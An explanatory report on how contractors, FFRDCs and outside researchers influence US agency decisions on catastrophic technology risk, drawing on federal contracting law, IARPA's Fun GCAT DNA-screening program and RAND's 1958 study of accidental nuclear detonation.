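# How government contractors and outside researchers influence agency decisions on catastrophic technology risk

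## Who works for an agency, and which decisions are reserved for officials

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology will kill or harm people across a whole country or more, by accident or on purpose. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, attacks on computer networks and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, federal agencies make most of the government's working decisions about these dangers, including which research to fund, which experiments to restrict and which safeguards to require. Federal officials sign those decisions, but companies, research centres, universities and think tanks do much of the analysis behind them. Some of these analysts work in the agency's offices, while others have never been there.

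Under federal law, only an official may award a contract or decide policy, but almost anyone may give advice. Contractors and outside researchers can therefore influence an official's decision by supplying the ideas behind it.

### The positions around an agency

A career civil servant is a permanent employee who is paid from the agency's budget, takes instructions from a supervisor there and may stay for decades. Political appointees are also paid by the government, but they answer to the agency head or the president and leave by the end of the administration. A program manager at a research agency such as DARPA, which funds high-risk projects for the Defense Department, is also an official and usually serves a fixed term of a few years under an office director. The manager designs a research program and decides how to spend its budget.

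An academic can temporarily do an official's work without giving up a university post. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, a university, nonprofit or state government may lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The home institution often keeps paying the employee's salary, and the agency reimburses an agreed share. The agency directs the employee's work, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies as it does to agency staff.

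A support contractor (SETA, for systems engineering and technical assistance) may sit next to agency employees and attend the same meetings. But a company pays, supervises and formally instructs the contractor, while the agency sets tasks through the contract. The job lasts as long as the contract, commonly a year at a time with options for several more.

Federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, have a closer tie to government than an ordinary firm does. An outside organisation runs the centre under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency; RAND and MITRE, both nonprofits, run several. The centre pays its analysts with the sponsor's money and directs their work on tasks agreed with the sponsor. Each agreement lasts up to five years, but sponsors tend to renew, and some centres are many decades old. A consultant on a commissioned study has a much shorter connection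 to the agency, which pays the consultant's firm to answer a question set out in a contract. The relationship can end when the firm delivers its report.

Think-tank researchers do not need a contract with the agency. Foundations, companies or governments pay their employers, the agency gives them no instructions, and they can continue their work for as long as the funding lasts. Advisory committee members meet a few times a year to answer the agency's questions. Many are unpaid except for travel costs, and the committee's charter normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it.

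Nobody has a full count of the people who work under federal contracts. Paul Light, a political scientist at New York University, estimated in a 2017 paper for the Volcker Alliance, a public administration nonprofit, that there were about 3.7 million in 2015, compared with about 2 million federal civilian employees. He used an economic model to estimate the number of jobs from contract spending. His estimate predates the federal staff cuts of 2025. It includes shipyard workers as well as analysts, and nobody knows how many of the 3.7 million advised on policy.

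### What only an official may do

Work reserved for federal employees is legally called an "inherently governmental function". The main statutory definition comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998. *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) explains that Congress passed the act to push agencies towards private suppliers, and defined the government's own work to contrast it with commercial work. A function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This includes work that requires discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making the government's decisions. Examples are binding the United States by contract, policy or regulation, directing federal employees, and controlling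 public money.

Congress also excluded two kinds of work from the definition. The first is routine internal work such as mail and building security. The second is gathering information for officials and giving them advice, opinions, recommendations or ideas. Outside expertise on technology risk mostly enters government through the second exclusion.

*Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations* (2010), a Congressional Research Service report, divides government work into what officials must do, what they should do and what private firms can do as well. The "must" group has arguably changed least since the founding, and Presidents and Congress have fought mainly over the "should" group. In 1955, Eisenhower's administration declared that the government would not start or carry on any commercial activity that private business could provide. The George W. Bush administration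 proposed to presume every function commercial unless an agency justified keeping it. President Obama's 2009 memorandum on contracting leaned toward keeping work in government.

Congress had meanwhile told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to produce one consistent definition of an inherently governmental function. *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), issued by OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), kept the FAIR Act's wording and added two tests. The first reserves for officials any work that by its nature exercises sovereign power, such as arresting a person or representing the United States at an intergovernmental meeting. The second reserves work based on the discretion it involves. A task meets this test if performing it commits the government to one course of action where at least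 two exist, unless existing policy already sets a range of acceptable decisions and keeps the choice under an official's meaningful oversight. OFPP first addressed the letter to civilian agencies, then corrected it in 2012 to address all executive departments.

An invented example shows how the discretion test works. A health agency must decide which experiments on dangerous viruses need a special safety review, and it hires a consultancy to study the question. The firm's analysts choose a method for estimating the risk of an escape, decide which scientists to interview, draft three possible thresholds and recommend the middle one. An official reads the report, asks the firm to redo one calculation and picks the strictest threshold. All of the firm's work is proper for a contractor, because the letter allows contractors to use discretion in developing options as long as they have no authority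 to decide the overall course of action and an official can override them. OFPP's list of acceptable discretion includes choosing techniques, deciding whom to consult and "emphasizing certain conclusions".

Suppose the contract is the same, but the agency has nobody who can check the risk model, the decision is due in two days, and the official signs the firm's draft unchanged. OFPP ruled out contractor work so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision. A formal power to say no is not enough unless the agency also has staff with the expertise and time to reach an independent view. Whether the arrangement is proper therefore depends on staffing and deadlines, which an outsider would struggle to learn about from the contract.

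OFPP likewise distinguished drafting a policy from determining its content. It reserved "determining the content and application of regulations" for officials, but classed drafting policy documents, running feasibility studies, preparing strategy options and helping to develop regulations as "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do closely associated work, but the agency must first give special consideration to using its own employees, and must watch the contractors more closely if it hires them. Bridget Dooling and Rachel Augustine Potter have studied contractors doing this work in federal rulemaking. FFRDCs may also do closely associated work, but their employees, like those of other contractors, may not make the final decision. OFPP reserved even the drafting of a few documents: testimony to Congress, replies to congressional letters, answers to auditors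 and the agency's official proposals for legislation.

OFPP received comments from more than 30,350 respondents on its 2010 draft. About 30,000 of them sent the same form letter, asking it to reserve closely associated work for officials as well. About 240 sent a different form letter, expressing concern that agencies would avoid using helpful contractors. OFPP left closely associated work open to contractors, reasoning that relying on them is not in itself a cause for concern if officials manage them properly. It was more concerned about advisory services, where spending had grown disproportionately. In November 2010 it had told agencies to review their use of these services because of the risk of losing control of their own missions.

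To address that risk, OFPP added a category called "critical functions", which covers work an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of it. Contractors may do critical work as long as the agency keeps enough employees who can understand the problem, formulate alternatives and carry on if the contractor fails. This condition is hard to meet in a field with a handful of specialists outside government and fewer inside. An outsider could not sue over a breach of the letter, because it was guidance to agencies and created no enforceable rights.

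### The rewriting of 2025 and 2026

Contracting officers work mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's common rulebook for buying goods and services. A 2025 executive order set off a rewrite of the entire regulation. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, began by issuing model "class deviations", which let an agency use new text before the FAR is formally amended. Nearly all agencies adopted them. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, set 15 January 2026 as the date its contracting officers would start using the new versions.

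Subpart 7.5 of the *FAR Overhaul*, Part 7, keeps the central prohibition: "Contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions." It then lists reserved and borderline work. The table shows some of these entries beside OFPP's.

| Task | 2011 policy letter | Overhauled FAR, Part 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Determining agency policy | Reserved, "such as determining the content and application of regulations" | Reserved, "such as deciding the application of regulations" |
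| Studies and strategy options for policy | Open to contractors, with closer oversight | Open to contractors, but may "cross the line" |
| Helping to develop regulations | Open to contractors, with closer oversight | Open to contractors, but may "cross the line" |
| Drafting testimony to Congress | Reserved | Reserved |
| Drafting the agency's proposals for legislation | Reserved | Not listed |
| Choosing who receives a grant | Reserved | Not listed |
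| Voting on a source selection board, which picks the winning bidder | Reserved | Reserved |

The removal of the word "content" is the change most relevant to outside advisers. Its practical effect is probably small, because the list is not exhaustive and still includes determining policy, and the FAIR Act still treats binding the United States by regulation as inherently governmental. But an official who objects that a contractor has in effect written a rule can no longer cite that word in the FAR. The absence of grants may have nothing to do with the overhaul, since OFPP itself added them in 2011 to an older FAR list.

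Before an agency seeks bids for a service, one of its officials must also give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. The official should pay particular attention to how much the circumstances would restrict the discretion of the people using the contractor's product. This emphasis partly reflects OFPP's concern about pre-emption.

The day-to-day rules are in Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers service contracts. Agencies must give special oversight to contracts for recommendations, analyses and reports "that can influence government decision-making". They must assign enough qualified employees to that oversight, have contractors identify themselves in meetings where their status might be unclear, and ensure that documents disclose a contractor's part in them. They may not use an advisory contract to make policy or decisions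 that are the direct responsibility of officials, to get around limits on staff numbers, or to buy advice that is readily available within the government. An agency must find that suitable government staff are not readily available before it uses an ordinary contractor to help evaluate bids, but it can use an FFRDC without that finding.

Agencies are also limited in how closely they may supervise contractors. With few exceptions, an agency may not use a contract to hire people and then direct them as if they were its own employees, because that would bypass civil service hiring rules. An office that relies on support contractors therefore has to supervise them closely enough to keep control of its decisions, but not so closely that it takes over their employer's role. OFPP wrote in 2011 that an agency should not contract out work if keeping control would take so much supervision that the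 contractors effectively became its employees.

These rules may change again. In June 2026 OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules that would write the overhaul into the permanent regulation, and a notice from the FAR Council (2026) confirms that one of the proposed rules covers Parts 7 and 37. According to Wiley Rein, that rule would move the provisions on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37 and otherwise change little in Part 37. As the title of Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) indicates, a second round followed in September; it covered Part 35, which contains the rules on FFRDCs. The work was still going on at the start of October. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that Kevin Rhodes, who was leading it, had stayed on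 by request in a limited role.

### Conflicts of interest and advisory committees

Even a contractor that only gives advice can give bad advice because it has other business to protect. A contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other work could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage. It may have seen information its rivals lack, be assessing something in which it has a stake, or have written the ground rules for a competition it then enters.

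The codified rules in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the FAR address conflicts of interest chiefly by restricting what else a contractor may do. A company that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system, without overall responsibility for building it, may not supply the system or its major components. A company that helps write a work statement usually may not bid for the work, with exceptions such as when it is the only source. DARPA goes further and bars a firm from both advising it and performing research for it, unless it grants a waiver. The subpart includes an example that fits risk regulation well, in which a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not act as a consultant to the applicants during the contract or for a reasonable period afterwards. The subpart also applies to nonprofits, and an agency head or a delegate can waive any of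 its rules by finding that applying the rule would not serve the government's interest in the particular case.

In January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed new rules in *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025). The overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) did not adopt them, and the FAR Council plans to issue a policy later, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Both the existing and proposed rules apply to contracts, so they don't cover an unsolicited paper that a company-funded think tank sends to an agency.

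Advisory committees come under a separate statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. When an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to give it collective advice, it must normally publish a charter, balance the membership among points of view, put a federal officer in charge of the meetings and open them to the public, with exceptions for secret matters. Officials make the final decision after the committee gives its recommendations. Agencies can also lawfully get advice without meeting these requirements, by consulting people one at a time or hiring a contractor, and the public may then see less of that advice. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act did not cover a review panel that a contractor of the Environmental Protection Agency had picked and convened.

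### Tracing influence through a decision

A contractor with no power to decide may still have settled most of a policy, and a broad charter doesn't mean that a committee settled any of it. Finding out who did requires following a particular decision from start to finish, and six questions help with this.

The first question in assessing an outsider's influence is who framed the study, because whoever writes the statement of work has often ruled out some answers before the study begins. The second is who paid, and whether they could withhold the next contract. The third is what the outsider produced, since a dataset or a working device can constrain later choices in ways that a list of recommendations does not. The fourth is who made the decision, and whether that person had the staff and time to reject the advice. The fifth is what changed afterwards that would not have changed anyway. This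 is the hardest to establish, because officials often commission studies of things they already mean to do. The last is how long the change lasted. A new president can quickly revoke an executive order, while a lock on a warhead may stay in place for as long as the weapon does.

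## Support contractors and program managers at IARPA and DARPA

Jason Matheny (2017), then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), gave a talk on government careers to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies and takes much of its method from DARPA. Matheny said most people working at IARPA were contractors, because the agency needed more kinds of expertise than it could hire directly. He recommended contracting as a way to have influence "on the outside".

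Contractors were a much smaller share of the workforce across the intelligence agencies as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015) put their share at 27% in fiscal year 2007. A research agency needs few officials because outside teams do the research. In *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), Kathleen Fisher counted roughly 100 program managers at DARPA overseeing thousands of researchers.

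Matheny said in his talk that program managers were typically in their thirties, usually stayed no more than five years and had budgets of several tens of millions of dollars. His example was John Julias, a biologist who ran the Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats (Fun GCAT) program with a budget of more than $50 million.

Fun GCAT aimed to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories order DNA by sending companies a sequence, and a customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus, so many companies compare orders with the genomes of listed pathogens. According to IARPA's *Fun GCAT*, the screening methods of the time did not account for what a sequence does, could not handle short or heavily engineered sequences, and often left an expert to sort out the results. IARPA wanted software that would determine which organism any sequence comes from, what it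 does there and how dangerous it is.

### From an idea to an approved budget

DARPA expects new program managers to arrive with an idea. Joshua Elliott, who managed DARPA programs from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that a practice pitch is the biggest part of the job interview. About nine times out of ten, he said, the new manager ends up running a modified version of that idea or something else.

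A program manager's pitch follows a list of questions by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. The manager must explain what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost, how long it will take and which tests will show success. At DARPA, Fisher wrote, the manager gets thirty minutes to present to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer questions. At IARPA, an office director first decides whether the pitch is ready. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny compared the process to a cross between a dissertation defence and a pitch to a venture capitalist. He thought reviewers favoured ideas with a chance of success between about 5% and 50%.

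As director, Matheny added questions about misuse. Managers had to estimate how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody stole it. They also had to consider whether defences could be developed before or alongside offensive uses. Unlike a support contractor, a director has the authority to change what the managers of every later program must consider.

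A contractor can still have the idea for a program. Rob Rahmer joined IARPA as a support contractor in late 2011 or early 2012, after working in cyber operations. In the IARPA podcast episode *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, he said he had wanted to forecast cyber attacks instead of reacting to them. His contractor job gave him access to Matheny and Dewey Murdick, another IARPA official, who coached him on his pitch. The idea became a program called CAUSE, and Rahmer became a program manager to run it, since only an official could spend the money. He later directed one of IARPA's offices. The podcast's host knew of nobody else who had held all three positions.

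### Choosing the teams and managing their work

After agency leaders approve a budget, the program manager drafts a public call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. The announcement describes the goals, the tests and the kinds of team the agency wants. IARPA published Fun GCAT's call on 22 September 2016 and closed it on 8 November, which gave applicants less than seven weeks.

Support contractors help write these calls. Strategic Analysis, Inc.'s advertisement for a DARPA post, *SETA Technical Advisor (TS/SCI #26-023)*, lists duties that include helping the manager develop them and assisting in the technical evaluation of proposals. Both tasks matter, since a small change in a required test can rule out a whole approach before anyone applies. But the manager is responsible for the text, and officials choose the winners. Fisher relied on a committee of expert government employees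 to review proposals for her program. Elliott needed his office's leaders to sign off on his choices.

Fun GCAT had five lead research organisations: Battelle, Harvard, Signature Science, SRI International and Virginia Tech. Signature Science, a Texas company, led a team that included university groups. Its initial contract was worth $2.9 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *Signature Science-led team wins IARPA Fun GCAT contract*. IARPA could have dropped the team between phases, but Signature Science (2020) announced another $1.9 million for the third and final phase.

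After the contracts start, a manager can redirect the research without another competition. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on one approach to extracting causal knowledge from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of that system with one of them. He described meetings every six months with as many as 200 people, working calls five times a week and day-long site visits. Even with a good team of support contractors, he said, things began to get overlooked when he tried to run eight programs at once.

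Support contractors probably have the most influence at this stage. Rahmer's job was to review the research teams' progress for the program manager and report his analysis. Strategic Analysis, Inc. similarly wanted someone to assess the teams' results, track budgets and schedules, investigate the causes of problems and prepare briefings for government leaders. A manager with eight programs can't read every deliverable and may learn about a failing team mainly from a contractor's summary. The manager can reject the contractor's recommendation, but is less likely to notice a problem the contractor left out.

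### Testing, ending and handing over

IARPA also pays outside organisations to test what the research teams produce. Matheny said Julias spent a quarter of Fun GCAT's budget on testing and evaluation, which comes to at least $12.5 million. Rahmer said IARPA's programs generally spend a quarter to a third of their budgets this way. Fun GCAT's testers included the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, three national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the Army's infectious disease institute.

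The program manager chooses the measures of success, often with advice from these laboratories, and the testers report whether the teams have met them. The testers' results can end a program, which gives them influence that an ordinary support contractor lacks. Matheny told Statecraft that federally funded centres have reliable enough funding not to worry about irritating the government. By then he was running RAND, an organisation of the kind he was praising. His point about funding is still a good one, but it applies less to a company whose contract comes up for renewal every year.

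Rahmer used such evidence to recommend closing his own program, CAUSE, which had lost access to the data it needed to check its forecasts and had some results below target. Matheny agreed. Program managers make recommendations like this at reviews every six months, and the director makes the final decision.

If the research works, the manager tries to hand it over to an agency that will use it. Support contractors help draft the handover plans, and at IARPA the manager looks for interested agencies before the program starts. Matheny said that 70% of IARPA's work reached agencies, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He thought 50% would be healthier, since a higher rate suggested that IARPA was picking easy problems. The 70% figure counts transfers, so it includes any tools that agencies accepted and later stopped using.

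### Whether DNA companies used Fun GCAT's work

Fun GCAT's intended users included private DNA companies, which IARPA could not order to adopt anything. The program ran from June 2017 to September 2022 and produced three screening tools, FAST-NA, SeqScreen and ThreatSEQ (Palya and Nelson, 2026, *ADAPT*). It also identified functions for many viral genes that researchers had not yet described. Balaji, Kille and colleagues (2022, *SeqScreen*) intended the open-source SeqScreen for both DNA manufacturers and scientists studying microbes.

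At least one large manufacturer decided to use the work before the program ended. In April 2019, Twist Bioscience announced that it would use Battelle's ThreatSEQ. Twist had already worked with Battelle on Fun GCAT, so it knew the product well but was not an impartial judge of it.

A comparison by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides better evidence. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports how six screening tools performed on 999 DNA fragments, about half of them from regulated pathogens. Three of the tools came from the groups that had built Fun GCAT's software. All six caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. The paper also reports that many DNA companies have come to rely on such specialised tools.

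This result supports the claim that Fun GCAT's groups made useful products more than the claim that nobody else would have. The other three tools, Aclid, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, came from different groups and met the same standard. Their developers may have learned from Fun GCAT's published work, but nobody can say how much later they would have succeeded without it. The test also used fragments 200 base pairs (or "letters" of double-stranded DNA) long, so it could not confirm IARPA's claim that Fun GCAT's software performed stably on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs.

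The length of DNA that companies screen matters because a customer can split a dangerous gene into short pieces and order them separately. Federal guidance in 2010 told companies to check stretches of 200 base pairs, and new guidance in 2023 recommended going down to 50 by 2026. Palya and Nelson credit Fun GCAT with making that change possible. They were arguing for a successor program costing $65 million to $80 million, so they had a reason to stress both Fun GCAT's achievements and its unfinished work.

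The program's most ambitious aim, recognising dangerous sequences by what they do, remains unfinished. In *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) judged that widespread screening by function was not yet feasible, partly because databases of dangerous functions were small and expensive to build. Palya and Nelson agree that the field still has no workable definition of a dangerous sequence. They also describe a 2025 experiment in which Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences changed but their function probably did not. The worst-performing screening tool flagged 31% of the most plausible redesigns at first and 99% after its developers changed the software, but Wittmann's team warned that better AI design tools might undo the gain.

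Since 5 November 2026, a new national policy has required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers that screen both their customers and any ordered sequence of 50 base pairs or more. The government will phase in the requirement over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Science*. In the article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could still order many shorter pieces from different companies. The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers, and the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative called on Congress to cover them in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

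Fun GCAT probably made the 50-base-pair threshold easier to adopt, since officials can't realistically require a check that no software can perform. Whether the program caused the policy is much less clear. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding rules and a series of biosecurity incidents. DNA companies had also begun screening voluntarily by 2009, eight years before Fun GCAT started.

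IARPA's public description of Fun GCAT lists the research teams and the testers but no support contractors. The contractors' part in these results is unknown.

### How a person becomes a support contractor

People who want to work as support contractors apply to one of the companies that hold an agency's support contracts. DARPA's careers page *Government contractors* lists the firms that staff its offices, including Strategic Analysis, Inc. for the Adaptive Capabilities Office, Systems Planning and Analysis for the Tactical Technology Office, Amentum Services for aerospace projects and Guidehouse for operations. The jobs range from financial analyst and contract specialist to scientist, and some contractors work across several programs or offices.

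The job Strategic Analysis, Inc. advertised required a master's degree in a technical field, three to five years of experience managing or supporting research, and a project management certificate. It involved programs worth $10 million to more than $30 million each. The firm did not state a salary. The job also required an active Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, so this requirement favours those who have served in the armed forces or already worked for an agency or a cleared company. An academic expert on engineered viruses may find it easier to join an agency as a program manager on loan from a university, since the agency can then sponsor the clearance.

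DARPA also bars firms from both advising it and doing research for it. Otherwise, a firm that helped write a call for proposals and evaluate the responses could steer money to its own laboratory or learn its rivals' plans. A researcher who joins a support firm therefore cannot get DARPA research money through that employer.

The rule also limits which firms can do the work. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2012), in *Effective Acquisition Strategies for Systems Engineering and Technical Assistance (SETA)*, found that mergers among defence companies had greatly reduced the number of independent advisers. A large company that builds weapons may own a subsidiary that gives advice about them. Gansler, a former head of Pentagon procurement, and his colleagues wanted the Defense Department to encourage firms that only advise, but conceded that such firms have to give up other ways to grow. Much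 as the law does, they held that contractors could supply analyses and simulations but officials had to judge how much technical risk to tolerate.

A firm with no laboratory of its own still has a commercial interest in the advice it gives, because it wants the agency to renew its contract and the official who receives its analysis may have some say in that decision. A contractor who thinks a manager's favourite program is failing therefore has a reason to soften the criticism. DARPA's rule does not address this conflict, because it deals with competing lines of business.

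In July 2026, IARPA launched an online marketplace that matches companies' products with the intelligence agencies' needs (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*). A company that offers a product there is trying to influence what agencies buy, which is different from advising a program manager.

### Records of what contractors do, and the case for their memory

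A common argument for long-serving contractors is that they remember past programs. DARPA's program managers can serve at most six years, and IARPA's *Our People* reports more than 100 managers to date, all on fixed terms. A contractor who has supported three managers in a row might know which approach failed ten years ago and why. That knowledge could give the contractor more influence over a new manager than the job description suggests.

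Intelligence agencies can give "transfer of institutional knowledge" as the official reason for a contract, but their records show little sign that they do. In the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2007, unique expertise was the reason for 56% of contractors who worked alongside officials, and a shortage of funds for government staff was the reason for 11%. Cost savings, uncertain funding, sudden increases in work and one-off projects accounted for most of the rest. Only about 7% had no published reason, so institutional knowledge was the official reason for at most that share.

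The contractor records are poor, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 287 records for 2010 and 2011 from eight civilian intelligence bodies, including IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) reported that the number of contractors could not be checked for 37% of the records because the agencies had not kept the documents. Agencies also counted contractors differently. One contract came to 16 full-time workers based on hours billed, but would have come to 27 under another agency's method.

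GAO found no evidence for the stated reason for using a contractor in 40% of the records. Of the 102 records that gave "unique expertise" as the reason, 81 had no evidence that government staff lacked it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had given that reason for contracts that included preparing financial statements. These findings also make the 2007 figures less reliable, since agencies chose from similar reasons then.

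The records described the contractors' work accurately but in little detail. Agencies could choose only one of about 20 broad categories for each contract, and in at least 128 cases the chosen category left out some of the work. The inventory also didn't show which contractors were working closest to the decisions that the law reserves for officials. GAO warned against generalizing from its sample to all contracts, because the agencies had withheld some sensitive ones.

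Officials at one agency told GAO that they had brought in many of their contractors for their institutional knowledge and skills, yet the agency had not given that reason for a single contract. The officials may well have been right, because the form allowed only one reason and staff disagreed about what the choices meant. But no measurement supports their claim, and they had hired the contractors themselves.

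IARPA's own history is evidence against this. In 2019 the agency moved from College Park to Bethesda, both in Maryland, and Rahmer recalled that it lost talented people on both the government and contractor sides because of the longer commute. He and other experienced program managers took over their departing colleagues' programs. In that case officials preserved the institutional memory, and one of them was a former contractor. Gansler and colleagues complain that rapid turnover among senior defence officials wastes progress, which makes continuity elsewhere valuable. But they also praise contractors because the government can dismiss them quickly, and an agency that does so loses what those contractors remember.

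The argument from institutional memory is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Testing it would require data on how long support contractors stay with an office compared with its program managers, and neither IARPA nor DARPA appears to publish those data.

Later data on contractors are scarce. A law passed after GAO's report required the intelligence agencies to describe to Congress what their contract analysts and collectors do, but in 2015 the Congressional Research Service could not find public copies of the agencies' inventories. *Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence* (Smith, 2026) reports that IARPA's parent office had lost roughly 30% of its staff over five recent rounds of layoffs by July 2026. If IARPA lost officials at that rate and kept its support contracts, each remaining official would have more contractors' work to check. No public figures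 show whether this happened.

### What a chance of changing a decision is worth

Matheny's talk also included a calculation that makes government work look enormously valuable. Even a 10% probability of affecting a $10 billion decision, he said, "means a billion dollars in expectation". An expectation is an average over many repetitions. If ten people each had a one-in-ten chance of moving $10 billion, they would on average move $10 billion in total, or $1 billion each.

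He was talking about junior staff at the White House budget office, who may handle requests of that size, but a support contractor at IARPA seldom will. The calculation also has problems wherever it is applied, because it measures the money affected rather than the good done. Moving $1 billion from one program to an equally good one achieves nothing, and moving it to a worse one does harm. The calculation also attributes the whole change to the adviser, even though somebody else might have made it anyway.

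A fuller version needs a few more terms:

*value = p × B × [q × g − (1 − q) × h] × (1 − r)*

Here *p* is the chance that the advice changes the decision, *B* is the money at stake, and *q* is the chance that the change is an improvement. Each dollar moved gains *g* if the change is for the better and loses *h* if it is for the worse. The last variable, *r*, is the chance that the same change would have happened without the adviser.

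Suppose a support contractor reviews a research team that is due to receive $5 million for its next phase, and has a 10% chance of persuading the program manager to give the money to another team. Suppose also that 70% of such changes add 40 cents of value per dollar, the rest destroy 40 cents per dollar, and half of all the changes would have happened anyway. These numbers are all invented. The table applies the same assumptions to Matheny's $10 billion decision.

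| Stage of the calculation | Contractor, $5 million | Budget official, $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision × money at stake | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| After allowing for changes for the worse | $80,000 | $160 million |
| After removing what would have happened anyway | $40,000 | $80 million |

The corrections reduce the value in both columns by 92%. The official's figure is still very large, so Matheny's advice to consider such jobs could still hold. The contractor's $40,000 is for one decision, and a year's work might include ten like it.

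The contractor's influence is valuable only if their judgment is better than the manager's. If half of the changes are improvements, the expected value is zero, however persuasive the contractor is. If 40% are improvements, each such decision causes an expected $20,000 of damage, and a more influential contractor causes more damage.

The calculation is also too generous because it treats good and bad changes as equally likely to happen without the contractor. A program with independent testers will probably discover a weak team eventually, but few other people would make the same mistake as a contractor. If 60% of the good changes would have happened anyway but only 20% of the bad ones, the contractor's $40,000 falls to $8,000.

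Matheny later identified the same gap in how research agencies choose their programs. He told Statecraft that Heilmeier's questions do not include "Would this work get done otherwise?" and that managers tend not to examine rigorously who else is funding a problem.

Budgets are a crude measure of how much work on catastrophic risk matters. A $5 million choice between two DNA screening methods could matter far more than its price suggests if one would stop an attack that the other would miss. That possibility raises both *g* and *h*, making good advice more valuable and bad advice more dangerous. A contractor who wants to do good should look hardest for the faults that neither the manager nor the testers are likely to find.

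## RAND's 1958 study of accidental nuclear detonation and the locks on nuclear weapons

RAND's analysts in the 1950s had more say in what they studied than support contractors at IARPA, who mostly assess research that an official has already decided to fund. RAND did most of its work under one broad contract that the Air Force kept renewing, and its staff could propose their own subjects. The National Academies (2023), in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, credit RAND with leading much of the early American thinking about nuclear strategy.

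Fred Iklé, a Swiss-born sociologist at RAND, studied the risk that an American nuclear weapon would explode by accident or that someone would set one off without authorization. He worked with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician, and RAND issued their memorandum, RM-2251, on 15 October 1958. According to The President and the Bomb (2018), an online collection of documents on nuclear command, Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Iklé had the idea early, but others did more to bring about the order.

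### Why officials were already worried

Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear capsule, which crews normally kept outside the bomb until they needed it, so a fire or a fall could set off only the ordinary explosive. From 1957 the armed forces received "sealed-pit" weapons, which always contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, had also begun to keep some aircraft on the ground fuelled and loaded with bombs. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, William Stevens (2001) describes how these two changes coincided. Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, a contractor-run laboratory that designed the electrical and mechanical parts of nuclear weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for building them.

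Several people inside the weapons program saw the danger before RAND's memorandum appeared. Concerns raised by Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles led to a board of officers that reviewed 14 sealed-pit projects in early 1957 and made 18 recommendations. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group warned in its study of a new missile warhead that anyone who knew the circuits could detonate it, given "a handful of equipment, a little time" and the intent. The same was true of every other warhead the group had investigated.

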